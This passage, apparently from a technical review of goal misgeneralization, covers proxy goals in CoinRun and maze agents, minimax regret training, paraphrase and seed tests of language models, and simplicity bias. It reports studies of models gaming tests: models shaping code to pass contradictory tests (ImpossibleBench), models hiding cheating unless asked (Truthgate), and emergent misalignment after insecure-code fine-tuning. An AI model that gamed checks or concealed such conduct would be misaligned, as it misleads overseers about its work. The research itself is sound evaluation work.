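Langosco and colleagues counted incompetence and pursuit of the wrong goal separately. They recorded a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck on levels like those in training, and goal misgeneralization when it missed the moved coin but still reached the end of the level. As a stricter control, the only route to the right could include the same jump that the agent needs to reach the moved coin. An agent that makes that jump but runs past the coin probably has the skill to reach it.

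The opposite mistake is to count coins the agent hit by accident as evidence that it was pursuing them. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a conventionally trained agent on 50,000 *CoinRun* levels with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a crude program that moved right at every step, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the trained agent did slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In some levels, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

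Placing the coin at random is therefore a rather weak way to separate the rival goals, because a single success gives a likelihood ratio of at most $1/0.555 \approx 1.8$.

A tester can make an object invisible to measure how often an agent reaches it by chance. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) did this in a small maze in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. An agent heading for one object stepped on an invisible second one about 20% of the time, so they treated reaching an object first in 80% of runs as a full preference for it. Langosco and colleagues also used an invisible coin as their baseline in CoinRun. Even their agents that had only ever seen the coin at the end of the level missed the visible coin less often than agents missed the invisible one, so the coin may have influenced them somewhat.

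### Moving the coin during training

A developer can also add training inputs on which the rival goals lead to different behavior. Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents, varying the share of levels in which the coin was placed at random. Random placement in 2% of the training levels led to a large improvement, and larger shares helped further.

Shah and colleagues instead varied the range of coin positions. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level later collected coins anywhere in the level, so the training data didn't have to include every position the agents would meet later.

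Neither figure is a safe rule for other tasks. In a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the target was a piece of cheese in the upper right corner. When they varied its position within a region around that corner, the agent kept using the location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This may be because an agent that goes to roughly the right corner is already close to the cheese, whereas an agent that runs past a coin gets nothing unless it turns back.

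### Searching for separating levels automatically

Both experiments relied on people who already knew which feature to vary. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studied whether an algorithm could by itself find the rare levels where the rival goals lead to different behavior, and train on them more often. The method doesn't require anyone to name the proxy goal.

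They begin with a definition. Let $R$ be the intended goal, $\tilde R$ the proxy goal and $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ the average return, or total reward with later rewards discounted, that a policy $\pi$ earns in level $\theta$ under $R$. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal:

$$\arg\max_\pi V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_\pi V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

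A distinguishing level with margin $C$ is a separating input on which at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than $C$ short of the best possible return under the intended goal.

The definition excludes some levels that look suitable. If a mouse is meant to fetch cheese and the proxy is "go to the top left-hand corner", moving the cheese out of the corner usually makes a distinguishing level. But if walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, every policy earns zero under the intended goal. All policies are then optimal under that goal, so the level can't distinguish it from the proxy. Testers therefore need to check that a proposed input can be solved.

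Standard training maximizes the average return over a fixed mixture of levels. Suppose that a share $\alpha$ of them are distinguishing and that returns lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so

$$V^R(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) \geq V^R(\pi_{\text{best}}) - \alpha.$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.01 and training stops within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may well stop at this policy. The same policy can do very badly after deployment, when most levels may be distinguishing. The proof shows only that this outcome is possible, and the inductive bias affects whether it happens.

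The alternative is to train against regret, which is the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the policy actually gets:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose regret is smallest when an adversary, in practice another algorithm, picks the mixture $\Lambda$ of levels that makes it largest:

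$$\min_\pi \max_\Lambda G^R(\pi;\Lambda).$$

A mouse that ignores cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is within reach but not in the corner, so the adversary picks those levels, however rare they were originally. A policy that is optimal in every level would have zero regret. If training gets within $\varepsilon$ of zero, the average regret is at most $\varepsilon$ on any mixture of levels the adversary could have chosen. This covers levels met after deployment only if the adversary could have chosen them too. The guarantee is weaker if the agent can't see everything relevant about the level.

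Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three sets of randomly generated mazes:

- In Cheese in the Corner, the proxy was going to the top left-hand corner.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and the proxy was going to the dish.
- In Keys and Chests, modelled on the earlier experiment, the proxy was collecting keys for their own sake.

They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Standard training used domain randomization, which drew levels at random from this mixture. For regret training, they used two algorithms. A version of prioritized level replay stores the levels with the highest regret and trains on those. ACCEL also makes small random edits to stored levels, such as adding or removing a wall, to produce similar ones. In the main experiments, the edits couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing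 one.

Under standard training, agents learned the proxy goal unless at least about 10% of levels were distinguishing levels in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, or about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun would have been too little in two of these three mazes. In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret methods worked at 1%, and some worked at lower shares. The best combination was ACCEL with an exact calculation of regret, which was robust in all three mazes at every share above zero, down to 0.001%.

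The share needed also depends on how the agent perceives the level. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers encoded the dish's position six times in the agent's input and the cheese's only once, to bias the agent towards the proxy. When each position was encoded once, even standard training worked fairly well with small shares.

Longer training only partly made up for a shortage of distinguishing levels. When these levels made up 0.1% of the training levels in Cheese on a Dish, standard training gradually overcame the fault as it continued past the usual 200 million steps. At lower shares, standard training still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret methods did after 200 million.

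### Measuring the return on the proxy goal

Agents could also have scored low on the distinguishing levels because they couldn't navigate unfamiliar mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ruled this out with two further measurements. The first was the return on ordinary levels, which was high for every method and mixture, except for agents in Keys and Chests that had never trained on an ordinary level.

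They then scored the agents on how well they achieved the proxy goal in the distinguishing levels. An agent got a point for reaching the corner for the first time, or for reaching the dish. For Keys and Chests, they recorded the average number of keys the agent was carrying, because these levels had at most three chests and any keys beyond three were useless. They did not use these scores in training. Agents had a high return on the proxy where their return on the intended goal was low, so they could navigate the unfamiliar levels but were using that ability to pursue the proxy.

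The same measurement would be useful in ordinary testing. A drop in return on both goals suggests incompetence, while a drop on the intended goal but not on the proxy suggests goal misgeneralization.

### Where regret training fails

The algorithms can increase the number of distinguishing levels only if they encounter some. When the original mixture contained none, neither replay nor ACCEL's restricted edits could help. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried edits that could move the cheese anywhere, and ACCEL then prevented the fault even with that mixture. But these edits worked because the researchers had allowed the cheese's position to change.

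The method can also fail because of its estimate of regret. Outside simple mazes, researchers usually can't calculate the best possible return, so the practical version uses the highest return the agent has achieved in that level. An agent that has never done well in a distinguishing level then appears to have little regret there. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than standard training. Because the estimate depends on the agent's own performance, it can reflect the agent's error. The exact calculation avoids this problem because a separate algorithm works out the best possible return from the maze itself.

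Choosing levels by low return instead of high regret doesn't solve this. When the researchers had the adversary choose the levels with the lowest return in Cheese in the Corner, the mouse couldn't reach the cheese in about 80% of the stored levels for most mixtures. The agents then failed to learn even the ordinary levels. A tester who searches for a model's worst scores will likewise collect many impossible tasks, unless the tester can tell what score was achievable.

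The researchers took one maze with a fixed starting point, put the cheese in each of 122 positions in turn, and found that some agents that did well overall still failed at particular positions. A test that uses only a few inputs to separate the rival goals can easily miss such failures. The method also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels, where a developer is least likely to have checked it.

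### Goals missing from the list

The procedure tests only the rival goals listed in the table, so a clear result can still mislead if the right goal isn't among them. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 runs, leaving out those in which the red line blocked the way. If the only candidates are "find the yellow thing" and "find the line", the result clearly favours colour.

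Ramanauskas and Şimşek repeated the experiment in a simpler maze with 100 agents, and most of them strongly preferred the gem to the red line. But when the line was green, many preferred it to the gem. By the same reasoning, these agents had learned the shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose a different explanation. The agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow shows up in both the red and the green grid. During training, an agent could learn to find the line through either grid, and which one it used was arbitrary. An agent that relied on the red grid would hardly notice a green line, so it went for the gem. The agents' preference between a green and a red line accounted for 56% of the variation in their original choice between the gem and the red line, which supports the explanation but leaves much of the variation unexplained.

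A tester who tried only the red line would have reported that the agents follow colour, and could have repeated the test in thousands of mazes without finding a reason to doubt it. A tester can run an automatic search for levels with high regret without knowing which goal they missed, but the level generator must still be able to change the colour of the line.

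## Rewording the prompt

A language model takes its task from a prompt, so a tester can vary the wording of the request as well as the situation in which the model acts. A paraphrase may expose a reading that depends on an odd phrase. But rewording does not change the model's weights or the associations it has learned between kinds of request and kinds of response. A faithful paraphrase of an ambiguous request will be ambiguous in the same way. Often a single person or model writes all the paraphrases, so the writer's misunderstandings can appear in every one.

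### One instruction with two readings

Suppose a developer tells a coding agent, "Make all the tests pass." The program calculates invoices, and each test checks one invoice total against an expected value. The developer wants customers to pay the right amount, but the agent has the proxy goal "make the test report show success".

The developer might reword the instruction as "get every test passing", "ensure that no test fails" or "I need a clean test run". Each wording fits both goals. If an ordinary bug is causing the failures, both goals lead to the same behaviour, which is fixing the bug. A hundred such paraphrases would be surface variations, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

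The developer could tell the goals apart by adding a case where they lead to different behavior. For example, one test might expect the wrong total, so that a correct program fails it. An agent with the intended goal would leave that test failing and report the mistake, while an agent with the proxy goal would find a way to pass it.

With the faulty test in place, a prompt that states the purpose also becomes informative: "The tests are there to make sure we charge the right amount. Fix the program so that we do." If the agent now reports the faulty test instead of working around it, the short instruction was probably too ambiguous. If it still works around the test, the cause is more likely something it learned in training.

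The developer could also add a sentence to the instruction that covers the case, such as "If a test is wrong, leave it and tell me." This is sensible when the aim is to get the work done. It is less useful for detecting a misreading, because the added sentence may correct it. An agent that behaves well with the longer instruction may still misread the short one.

### The same ambiguity in a real test

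Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) studied nearly the same situation in *ImpossibleBench*. They took programming problems with a written specification and tests, then added tests that contradicted the existing ones. For example, one test might require a function to return 4 for the input 2, and another might require 5. No program that follows the specification can pass both, so a pass shows that the model prioritized a passing test report over the specification.

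The researchers tried four instructions, all of which told the model to follow the specification and not to modify the tests. The loosest also told it to pass all tests, and the next loosest left that out. With either one, OpenAI's models GPT-5 and o3 passed more than 85% of the impossible problems. The strictest instruction told the model to stop and explain if it found a test that conflicted with the specification, and not to shape the code around such tests. This cut the rate to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3.

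The four instructions made no statistically significant difference to performance on the ordinary problems. Someone who tested only those problems would have concluded that wording hardly mattered.

The strictest instruction both named the case and forbade the workaround, so the comparison doesn't show which of these helped. It was also much less effective on larger tasks from real software projects, where GPT-5 passed 54% of the impossible tasks under a strict instruction and 66% under a looser one. This suggests ambiguous wording was only a small part of the problem there.

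### Asking what would count as failure

The developer in the illustration could also ask the agent what result it would count as a failure. If it answers "any test that still fails", the developer can spot the misreading before any work begins. The answer "a customer paying the wrong amount" is less informative, because an agent with the proxy goal might well give it too. A model can learn a good explanation of what tests are for from its training text, whatever goal its later training gave it.

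Behaviour is better evidence than what a model says about itself, because it shows which goal the model follows when two goals conflict. In *Truthgate* (2026), three Claude 5.5 models that had cheated on impossible programming tasks always admitted it when asked, but almost never unasked. Models' statements about their own reliability are also weak evidence. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) asked 16 models how confident they were in their answers on six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). On every benchmark, the stated confidence was little or no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

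Asking the question can also change how the model behaves afterwards, because it brings up the fact that there is more than one way to fail. It is safer to ask in a separate conversation or after the work is done.

### How often rewording changes the answer

Most paraphrase studies use factual or mathematical questions, which have an answer key. They don't test goals directly, but they do show how stability relates to correctness. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) gives a simple measure of stability. For $k$ paraphrases of a question with answers $a_1, \dots, a_k$, the paraphrase consistency is the share of the most common answer:

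$$\text{PC@}k = \frac{\max_a |\{i : a_i = a\}|}{k}.$$

A model that gives the same answer to eight of ten paraphrases scores 0.8. The score doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so a model that gives the same wrong answer all ten times scores 1.

The largest of these studies is *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* by Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025). They tested 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, with five paraphrases of each question. On average, the models changed their answers across wordings on 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark.

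In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 13 models write free-form answers to reworded questions from four benchmarks of facts and mathematics. Rewording usually changed average accuracy by no more than five percentage points. But for up to 47% of the questions, a model's answers to different wordings received different grades. These changes barely show in the average because gains and losses cancel. For example, a small model, Qwen-3 1.7B, scored 16.9% on the TruthfulQA benchmark both with the original wordings and by majority vote over the paraphrases, but its original and majority-vote grades differed for 23% of the questions.

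*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four models that answer questions about images of tissue slides. Paraphrasing the prompt changed between 8% and 23% of the answers but did not detectably change accuracy.

If two wordings of a prompt mean the same thing and the question has one right answer, a model that answers them differently must be wrong at least once. As with random seeds, agreement between the answers doesn't prove that they are right.

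### How often stable answers are wrong

In results from Faghih and colleagues, GPT-4.1-Mini got the same grade on every wording for 82% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that are hard for most models, but it was right on every wording for only 8.4%. Roughly nine in ten of its stable results were therefore failures, mostly wrong answers, since it seldom declined to answer. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, more than nine in ten of its stable results were right. These figures compare only grades, so a model that gives a different wrong answer to each wording also counts as stable.

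Stable answers across rewordings are a better sign of accuracy in capable models. Lunardi and colleagues found that the correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.79 among models with more than 15 billion weights and −0.51 among smaller ones. Six of the small models averaged about 24%, roughly what guessing would give. They scored almost the same as each other on every benchmark, as if they had picked the same option number whatever the question, which would let them pass any paraphrase test.

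Newer models can also repeat the same wrong answer. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of gene measurements and asked for the top 20 genes in a group of borderline cases. The reference list came from a standard statistical program. Each model returned the same list in all ten runs. Gemini's list matched the reference exactly, but GPT-5.2's list and the reference shared only 14% of the genes that appeared on either, and Claude's list shared none with the reference.

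Riasat then compared two wordings of a similar request. Claude gave the same result for both, while Gemini's two lists had hardly any genes in common. Ranking the models by stability under rewording would therefore have put the least accurate one first. The experiment used only one table. One wording also stressed statistical significance while the other stressed the size of the effect, so some difference between the results may have been justified.

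SlideChat was the most stable of the four models in the pathology study. Its accuracy didn't drop when the researchers removed the slide or replaced it with the wrong one, so its answers apparently didn't depend on the slide. Rewording the questions could not have revealed this, but removing the slide did because it was a separating input.

Many testers ask the same question repeatedly instead of rewording it. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 further answers to each question that a model had got wrong, and counted the error as self-consistent if all 15 repeated it. Across nine models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights, self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly as the models grew, while other errors became much rarer. A method that checks whether repeated answers differ detected the self-consistent errors about as well as chance,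 or worse.

Having different people write the prompts doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed answers collected by 53 participants in a graduate course, who each wrote their own prompts and drew 50 answers per question. On a set of difficult science questions, when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. For 28% of the questions, the model was confidently wrong for every participant who tried them. However, an average of only 2.5 participants tried each question, and they may have exchanged code. A few of the questions also seemed to have a wrong answer key.

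Wu and colleagues left the question unchanged and put a harmless sentence in front of it. For instance, before asking which record a singer released in 2019, they added that an artist might release one in any year. On SimpleQA, the average gap between the consistency score and accuracy was 17 percentage points with this method and 41 with paraphrases, so the added sentences changed more of the wrong answers. Some questions on every benchmark still got answers that were consistent and mostly wrong.

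### Agreement created by the test itself

Sometimes the answers agree because of how the tester samples them. A language model writes an answer piece by piece, and at each step a program called a sampler picks at random among the likely continuations. A sampling seed fixes these picks. It is separate from the random seed of a training run, and changing it does not change the model's weights.

Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, had models answer the same set of questions 30 to 100 times and looked for groups of questions that a model got right on the same passes and wrong on the same passes. A model's knowledge doesn't change between passes, so any such group must come from the set-up of the test. Ali found no such groups in twelve runs where every answer had its own seed. They did appear in one run where all the questions in a pass shared a seed, and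 in two where the questions shared a few-shot prompt, which puts several worked examples before the question.

With a shared seed, the sampler uses the same random numbers for every question, so a draw that favours "B" favours it throughout the pass. Suppose a model is evenly split between "A" and "B" on two questions. It answers "B" to both a quarter of the time with separate seeds, but half the time with a shared seed.

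The total score for a pass doesn't reveal the link between answers, since the model gains on questions where "B" is right and loses on the rest. Ali found the link using the eigenvalues of the table of correlations between questions. A large eigenvalue means that many answers are right or wrong together. If answers are independent, the largest eigenvalue should stay below about 2.7. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 10.0 with a shared seed and 2.6 with separate seeds.

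Shared examples had subtler effects. Llama-3-8B tended to copy the answer letters of the examples. Qwen2.5-7B didn't, but its answers still agreed more between passes that had an example in common. All the models in these runs were small, and the method often misses links that involve only a few questions. But the same mechanism could affect a paraphrase test, because twenty wordings that share a seed or a set of examples may agree more than they would from the model's reading of them alone.

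A bias toward certain answer letters can also look like a belief. Ali gave 500 multiple-choice questions to 24 models, rotating the options so that each correct answer appeared once at every letter. Apart from general skill, the strongest pattern in the models' errors followed the letter of the correct answer rather than the question. This pattern depended heavily on one model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time in the original order. That model did well when the correct answer was at "A" and worse than random guessing when it was elsewhere. Without the rotation, the model would have seemed to know the answers to the questions whose correct option was "A".

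Paraphrasing the question leaves this preference untouched if the options stay in place, as they did in the study by Lunardi and colleagues. Ali's remedy is to count a question as correct only if the model gets it right in all four rotations. If a model guesses the letters with fixed probabilities $p_A$, $p_B$, $p_C$ and $p_D$, its chance of doing so is

$$p_A\,p_B\,p_C\,p_D \leq \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^4 = \tfrac{1}{256}.$$

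Under this rule, only a marginal pattern remained, and it depended on a few models. Ding found a similar effect on 48 science questions. When he shuffled the options, GPT-4.1-mini's majority answer kept the same content for only 35% of the questions.

### Writing the wordings and drawing the answers

Lunardi and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to write all their paraphrases, and Faghih and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini. Both models were also among those tested. GPT-4.1-mini checked its own paraphrases, and a second program checked them too. Human annotators then reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic checks in 92% to 98% of cases, so the paraphrases of these factual and mathematical questions were probably sound.

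GPT-4.1-mini was instructed to reject any paraphrase that added or removed a constraint. When an instruction is ambiguous, a paraphrase that settles the ambiguity adds a constraint, so this check would reject the versions of "make all the tests pass" that are most useful to the tester and keep the ones that are ambiguous in the same way.

It is better to have several people each write the instruction from its purpose, without seeing the original wording or one another's versions, and note what would count as failure. If they disagree, they have found an ambiguity before running any model. A model under test shouldn't write or approve the wordings, because the wordings may then reflect its own misreading.

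The tester should collect several answers for every wording, each with its own sampling seed. Taking the most probable continuation at each step instead removes the sampling noise but gives only one answer per wording. The tester should also rotate the order of any multiple-choice options and, if the prompt needs worked examples, use different ones for each wording.

Each wording should be tested on both an ordinary task and an input for which the intended goal and the misreading call for different outputs. The ordinary task can show sensitivity to phrasing, and the other input can expose a stable misreading.

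## Retraining with new random seeds

Retraining a model from a new random seed changes its weights, whereas rewording a prompt does not. But a hundred models trained this way still share their data, network design and training method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a hundred independent results would be. These shared factors may favour one reading of the goal so strongly that every seed leads to it.

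### What a seed changes

Training from scratch with a new seed changes all the starting weights and the order of the data. In reinforcement learning, a new seed can also change the training levels, as it did in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze experiments.

Fine-tuning runs usually start from the same pretrained weights, so a new seed changes much less. Many developers use LoRA, which keeps the pretrained weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the seed set only the starting values of some added weights and the order of the data. Even so, the variation between runs on a 1,000-question test was roughly twice the margin of 3.4 percentage points that comes from the choice of questions.

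Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, compared the effects of the two kinds of seed. They pretrained 278 small networks on statements about the positions of cities, such as the distance between two cities, then fine-tuned each network to calculate angles. The four cities in each fine-tuning question were either all in the Americas or all outside them, while the test questions mixed the two groups. The networks' final pretraining errors were within 5% of one another, but their accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%.

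Yang and Park then fine-tuned seven of the pretrained networks with 14 seeds each. The fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed, except in networks that were borderline between good and poor. Yang and Park traced the difference between good and poor networks to how they represented the cities internally. When two poor networks were trained to copy a good network's representation, their accuracy on the mixed questions rose to 27% and 28%. Training them to copy its outputs didn't help. So if all 14 fine-tuning seeds fail, the cause may be a single unlucky pretraining run.

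### Why networks favour simple rules

Simplicity bias has at least two sources, and the first is the order in which networks learn. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and learning some features reduces it much faster than learning others. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) describes this effect in a simplified two-layer network that starts from small weights. The network learns the components of its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a component of strength $s$ takes time proportional to $1/s$, so one a tenth as strong takes ten times as long.

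Larger networks learn in a similar order. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training, classifiers first learn how the averages of the classes differ, then how pairs of measurements vary together, and later more complicated patterns. Language models first learn which word follows which, then longer sequences. The paper cautions that networks may really be biased towards patterns that are unusually frequent in the data, which may also tend to be simple.

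This order matters when two features predict the same answer. Once a network gets the training examples right using the first feature, little error is left to make it learn the second. A CoinRun agent that already gets every coin by running to the right gains almost nothing by learning to recognize coins.

The second source is the number of weight settings that produce each rule. Suppose we choose all of a network's weights at random many times and keep only the settings that fit the training data. A rule that results whenever three particular weights each fall in the right tenth of their range will turn up once in a thousand tries, while a rule that needs six weights to do so will turn up once in a million.

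Real networks are more complicated, but Valle-Pérez and colleagues estimated how often random weights that fit the data would produce each rule. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) reports that these estimates correlated well with how often gradient descent found the same rules. If each seed works roughly like a random draw from the weights that fit the data, and the odds favor the simpler rule by 1,000 to 1, there is about a 90% chance that a hundred seeds will all lead to that rule.

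More training data can overcome the bias, but only if the data favour the more complex rule. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. Describing a rule costs $L$ bits, and its imperfect predictions cost a further $D$ bits per example on average. With $N$ examples the total is $L + ND$, so a complex rule becomes cheaper than a simple one when

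$$N > \frac{L_{\text{complex}} - L_{\text{simple}}}{D_{\text{simple}} - D_{\text{complex}}}.$$

If the complex rule takes 500 more bits to describe and saves 0.05 bits per example, the model should switch to it at 10,000 examples. If both rules fit the training data equally well, the complex rule saves nothing per example and the model never switches. This is why adding more CoinRun levels with the coin at the right-hand end doesn't help.

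Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits in which colour was a simple shortcut. As the amount of data changed, the networks switched between features in the order the theory predicts.

### Networks that agreed on the weaker feature

The clearest evidence that seeds can agree on a poor rule comes from Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They built datasets in which several features predicted a yes-or-no label, and measured each feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that separates the two labels as well as that feature allows. The boundary needs one piece if all the positive examples lie to the right of a line and all the negative ones to the left, and six if they alternate in seven bands.

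One theorem covers networks with one hidden layer (a single layer of units between input and output). In the training data, a simple feature and a feature with three bands each predict the label perfectly, and the remaining inputs are noise. With a probability that approaches 1 as the number of inputs grows, training puts almost all the useful weight on the simple feature, while the weights for the banded one hardly move from their starting values. Because those starting values are random, the result holds for nearly every seed when there are many inputs.

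The researchers shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, so that the feature no longer carried any information about the label. The shuffled examples served as separating inputs, showing which feature a network used. The networks could only guess when the simple feature was shuffled, but shuffling all the complex ones made no difference, even when there were 249. This result held for several network designs, three optimizers (versions of gradient descent), and starting weights ten times larger or smaller than usual. The networks could learn the complex features, since they did so perfectly when the simple one was missing.

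The preference persisted even when the simple feature was less accurate than the others. In one dataset, the simple feature carried no information in 10% of the examples, which limited its accuracy to 95%. Each of the other 49 features had seven bands and predicted every label correctly. For each of six network sizes, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues tried 180 combinations of training settings and kept the best. These networks scored 94% to 95% on test data, and shuffling the simple feature reduced their accuracy to 50%. Their accuracy on the training data was between 98% and almost 100%, so they had apparently memorized most of the examples in which the simple feature was uninformative, instead of learning a feature that would have classified them correctly.

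The noisy feature leaves about 0.1 bits per example unexplained, or about 4,000 bits over the 40,000 training examples. Under the compression theory, an optimal compressor would have switched to a banded feature if describing it required fewer than 4,000 extra bits. Either the bands required more than that for these networks, or the networks were not optimal compressors. In both cases, a developer can't assume that a network will learn the more accurate feature.

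Shah, Tamuly and colleagues also varied the starting weights far more than a new seed would, by blending the weights of a random network with those of one that already used the banded features. They then trained the blend on data that included the simple feature. When the trained network made up no more than half of the blend, the result relied only on the simple feature. Even a network that started with the fully trained weights, which are far from those an ordinary seed produces, came to use the simple feature as well.

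These datasets are artificial, and their features differ in complexity more clearly than those of most real tasks. The researchers only conjecture that the same bias explains failures elsewhere.

### When ensembles help

Averaging over seeds reduces only the errors that differ between networks, so an ensemble should fail when all its members rely on the same feature. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues tested this by making the simple feature uninformative in half of the examples. A network that relied only on that feature could classify the informative half correctly and half of the rest by chance, for 75% accuracy. Single networks scored about 75%, and so did ensembles of three, five and ten. The networks had learned essentially the same decision boundary, so they misclassified the same examples.

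The researchers then removed the simple feature and gave every feature five bands. Single networks again scored about 75%, this time because they had too few training examples and overfitted. But networks trained with different seeds now relied on different features and made different errors. Ensembles of five improved accuracy by about 15% and ensembles of ten by about 20%.

Both groups of single networks had the same accuracy, and only comparing their individual errors showed which group would benefit from an ensemble. A developer can make that comparison on any test set with known answers. More seeds are likely to help if the networks make different mistakes, but if they make the same ones, the developer has to change something else.

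### What seeds revealed about ordinary models

Much of the interest in retraining as a test comes from D'Amour and colleagues, who used it in 2020 to show that standard training leaves important behaviour undetermined. They trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 that differed only in the seed. The copies' accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points.

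Thirty copies of a larger classifier, all fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, varied by 0.1 points on ordinary images and by 1.9 points on images with greatly altered contrast.

For language, they pretrained the model BERT five times and fine-tuned each result with 20 seeds. On a task that asks which person a pronoun refers to, all the models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, but they differed much more in how closely their answers followed gender stereotypes about jobs. The correlation between a model's gender associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. High accuracy therefore didn't require a strong reliance on stereotypes, and a developer could not have inferred this from a single run.

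Comparing seeds does not reveal a loss of accuracy that all the classifiers share. In the same data, the average accuracy of the 50 classifiers fell from 75.9% to 19.7% on pixelated images, a loss of 56 points, while the standard deviation between seeds was 2.4 points. Part of the loss comes from the missing detail, which would make the images hard for any classifier, so not all of it is due to a shared misreading.

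### Maze agents with different goals

In the maze experiments, the seed affected whether an agent preferred the yellow gem or the green line. Most of the 100 agents still navigated well, so a developer who trained only one could have ended up with either apparent goal. Ramanauskas and Şimşek could compare so many seeds because a run in their simplified maze took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours. They trained more than 1,000 agents in all.

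Ramanauskas and Şimşek's explanation was that an agent could detect the yellow training line through either the red or the green colour grid. The maze's textured backgrounds were not evenly distributed across the grids, which may have made one of them easier to use. They therefore trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds. The results for red and green lines became much more alike, and the agents split roughly evenly when they had to choose between a red line and a green one. Many had no strong preference, which suggests that they had learned to use both grids.

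If the agents that chose the green line over the gem detected the line through the green grid, they were also following a colour, and most would ignore a line that was invisible in that grid. Agents from two groups of seeds can therefore make different choices while both groups misread the goal, so picking the group that looks right would not have fixed the problem.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also looked for rare behaviour by training 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three grids, and testing each on 11 pairs of objects in 1,000 levels per pair. Only one agent, which they called Agent-439 after its seed, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Another did worse than a randomly moving agent whenever both objects were lines visible in only one grid.

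The researchers found these agents by searching the results for anything unusual, and many of the outliers were unique in some way. The share of seeds with some odd preference is therefore probably higher than 1 in 512. Agent-439's particular preference appeared in only one of the 512 agents, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 92.

### How large a difference a seed can overturn

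The maze agents and the networks trained on banded features both fit the explanation that a new seed can change which of several similarly simple rules a network learns, but rarely makes it learn a much more complex one. In the maze, a rule that finds a line in the red grid is about as simple as one that finds it in the green grid, so small differences in the starting weights or the training levels can decide between them. The networks of Shah, Tamuly and colleagues also split between features when all the features had five bands. But when one feature needed a single cut and the others needed six, every seed led to the feature that needed one.

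The textured mazes suggest that there are intermediate cases. The backgrounds apparently made one grid somewhat easier to use, which changed how many agents used each grid without making them all use the same one.

This explanation has limited use for prediction, because a tester usually can't measure how simple two goals are for a particular network. "Get the coin" and "move right" look about equally simple in English, but a network has to learn what a coin looks like to follow the first, while repeating one action is nearly enough for the second.

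Inputs on which models trained with different seeds disagree are good candidates for separating inputs. If the models agree, either the data rule out every alternative or the alternatives are all harder for the network to learn, and retraining with another seed can't distinguish these two cases.

### Seeds and language models

Retraining large language models is expensive, so testers can rarely use more than a few seeds. Much of the evidence on fine-tuning concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code and its answers began to express a wish to harm people. The training examples fit both "write insecure code" and "be harmful in general", and the model had apparently learned something like the second.

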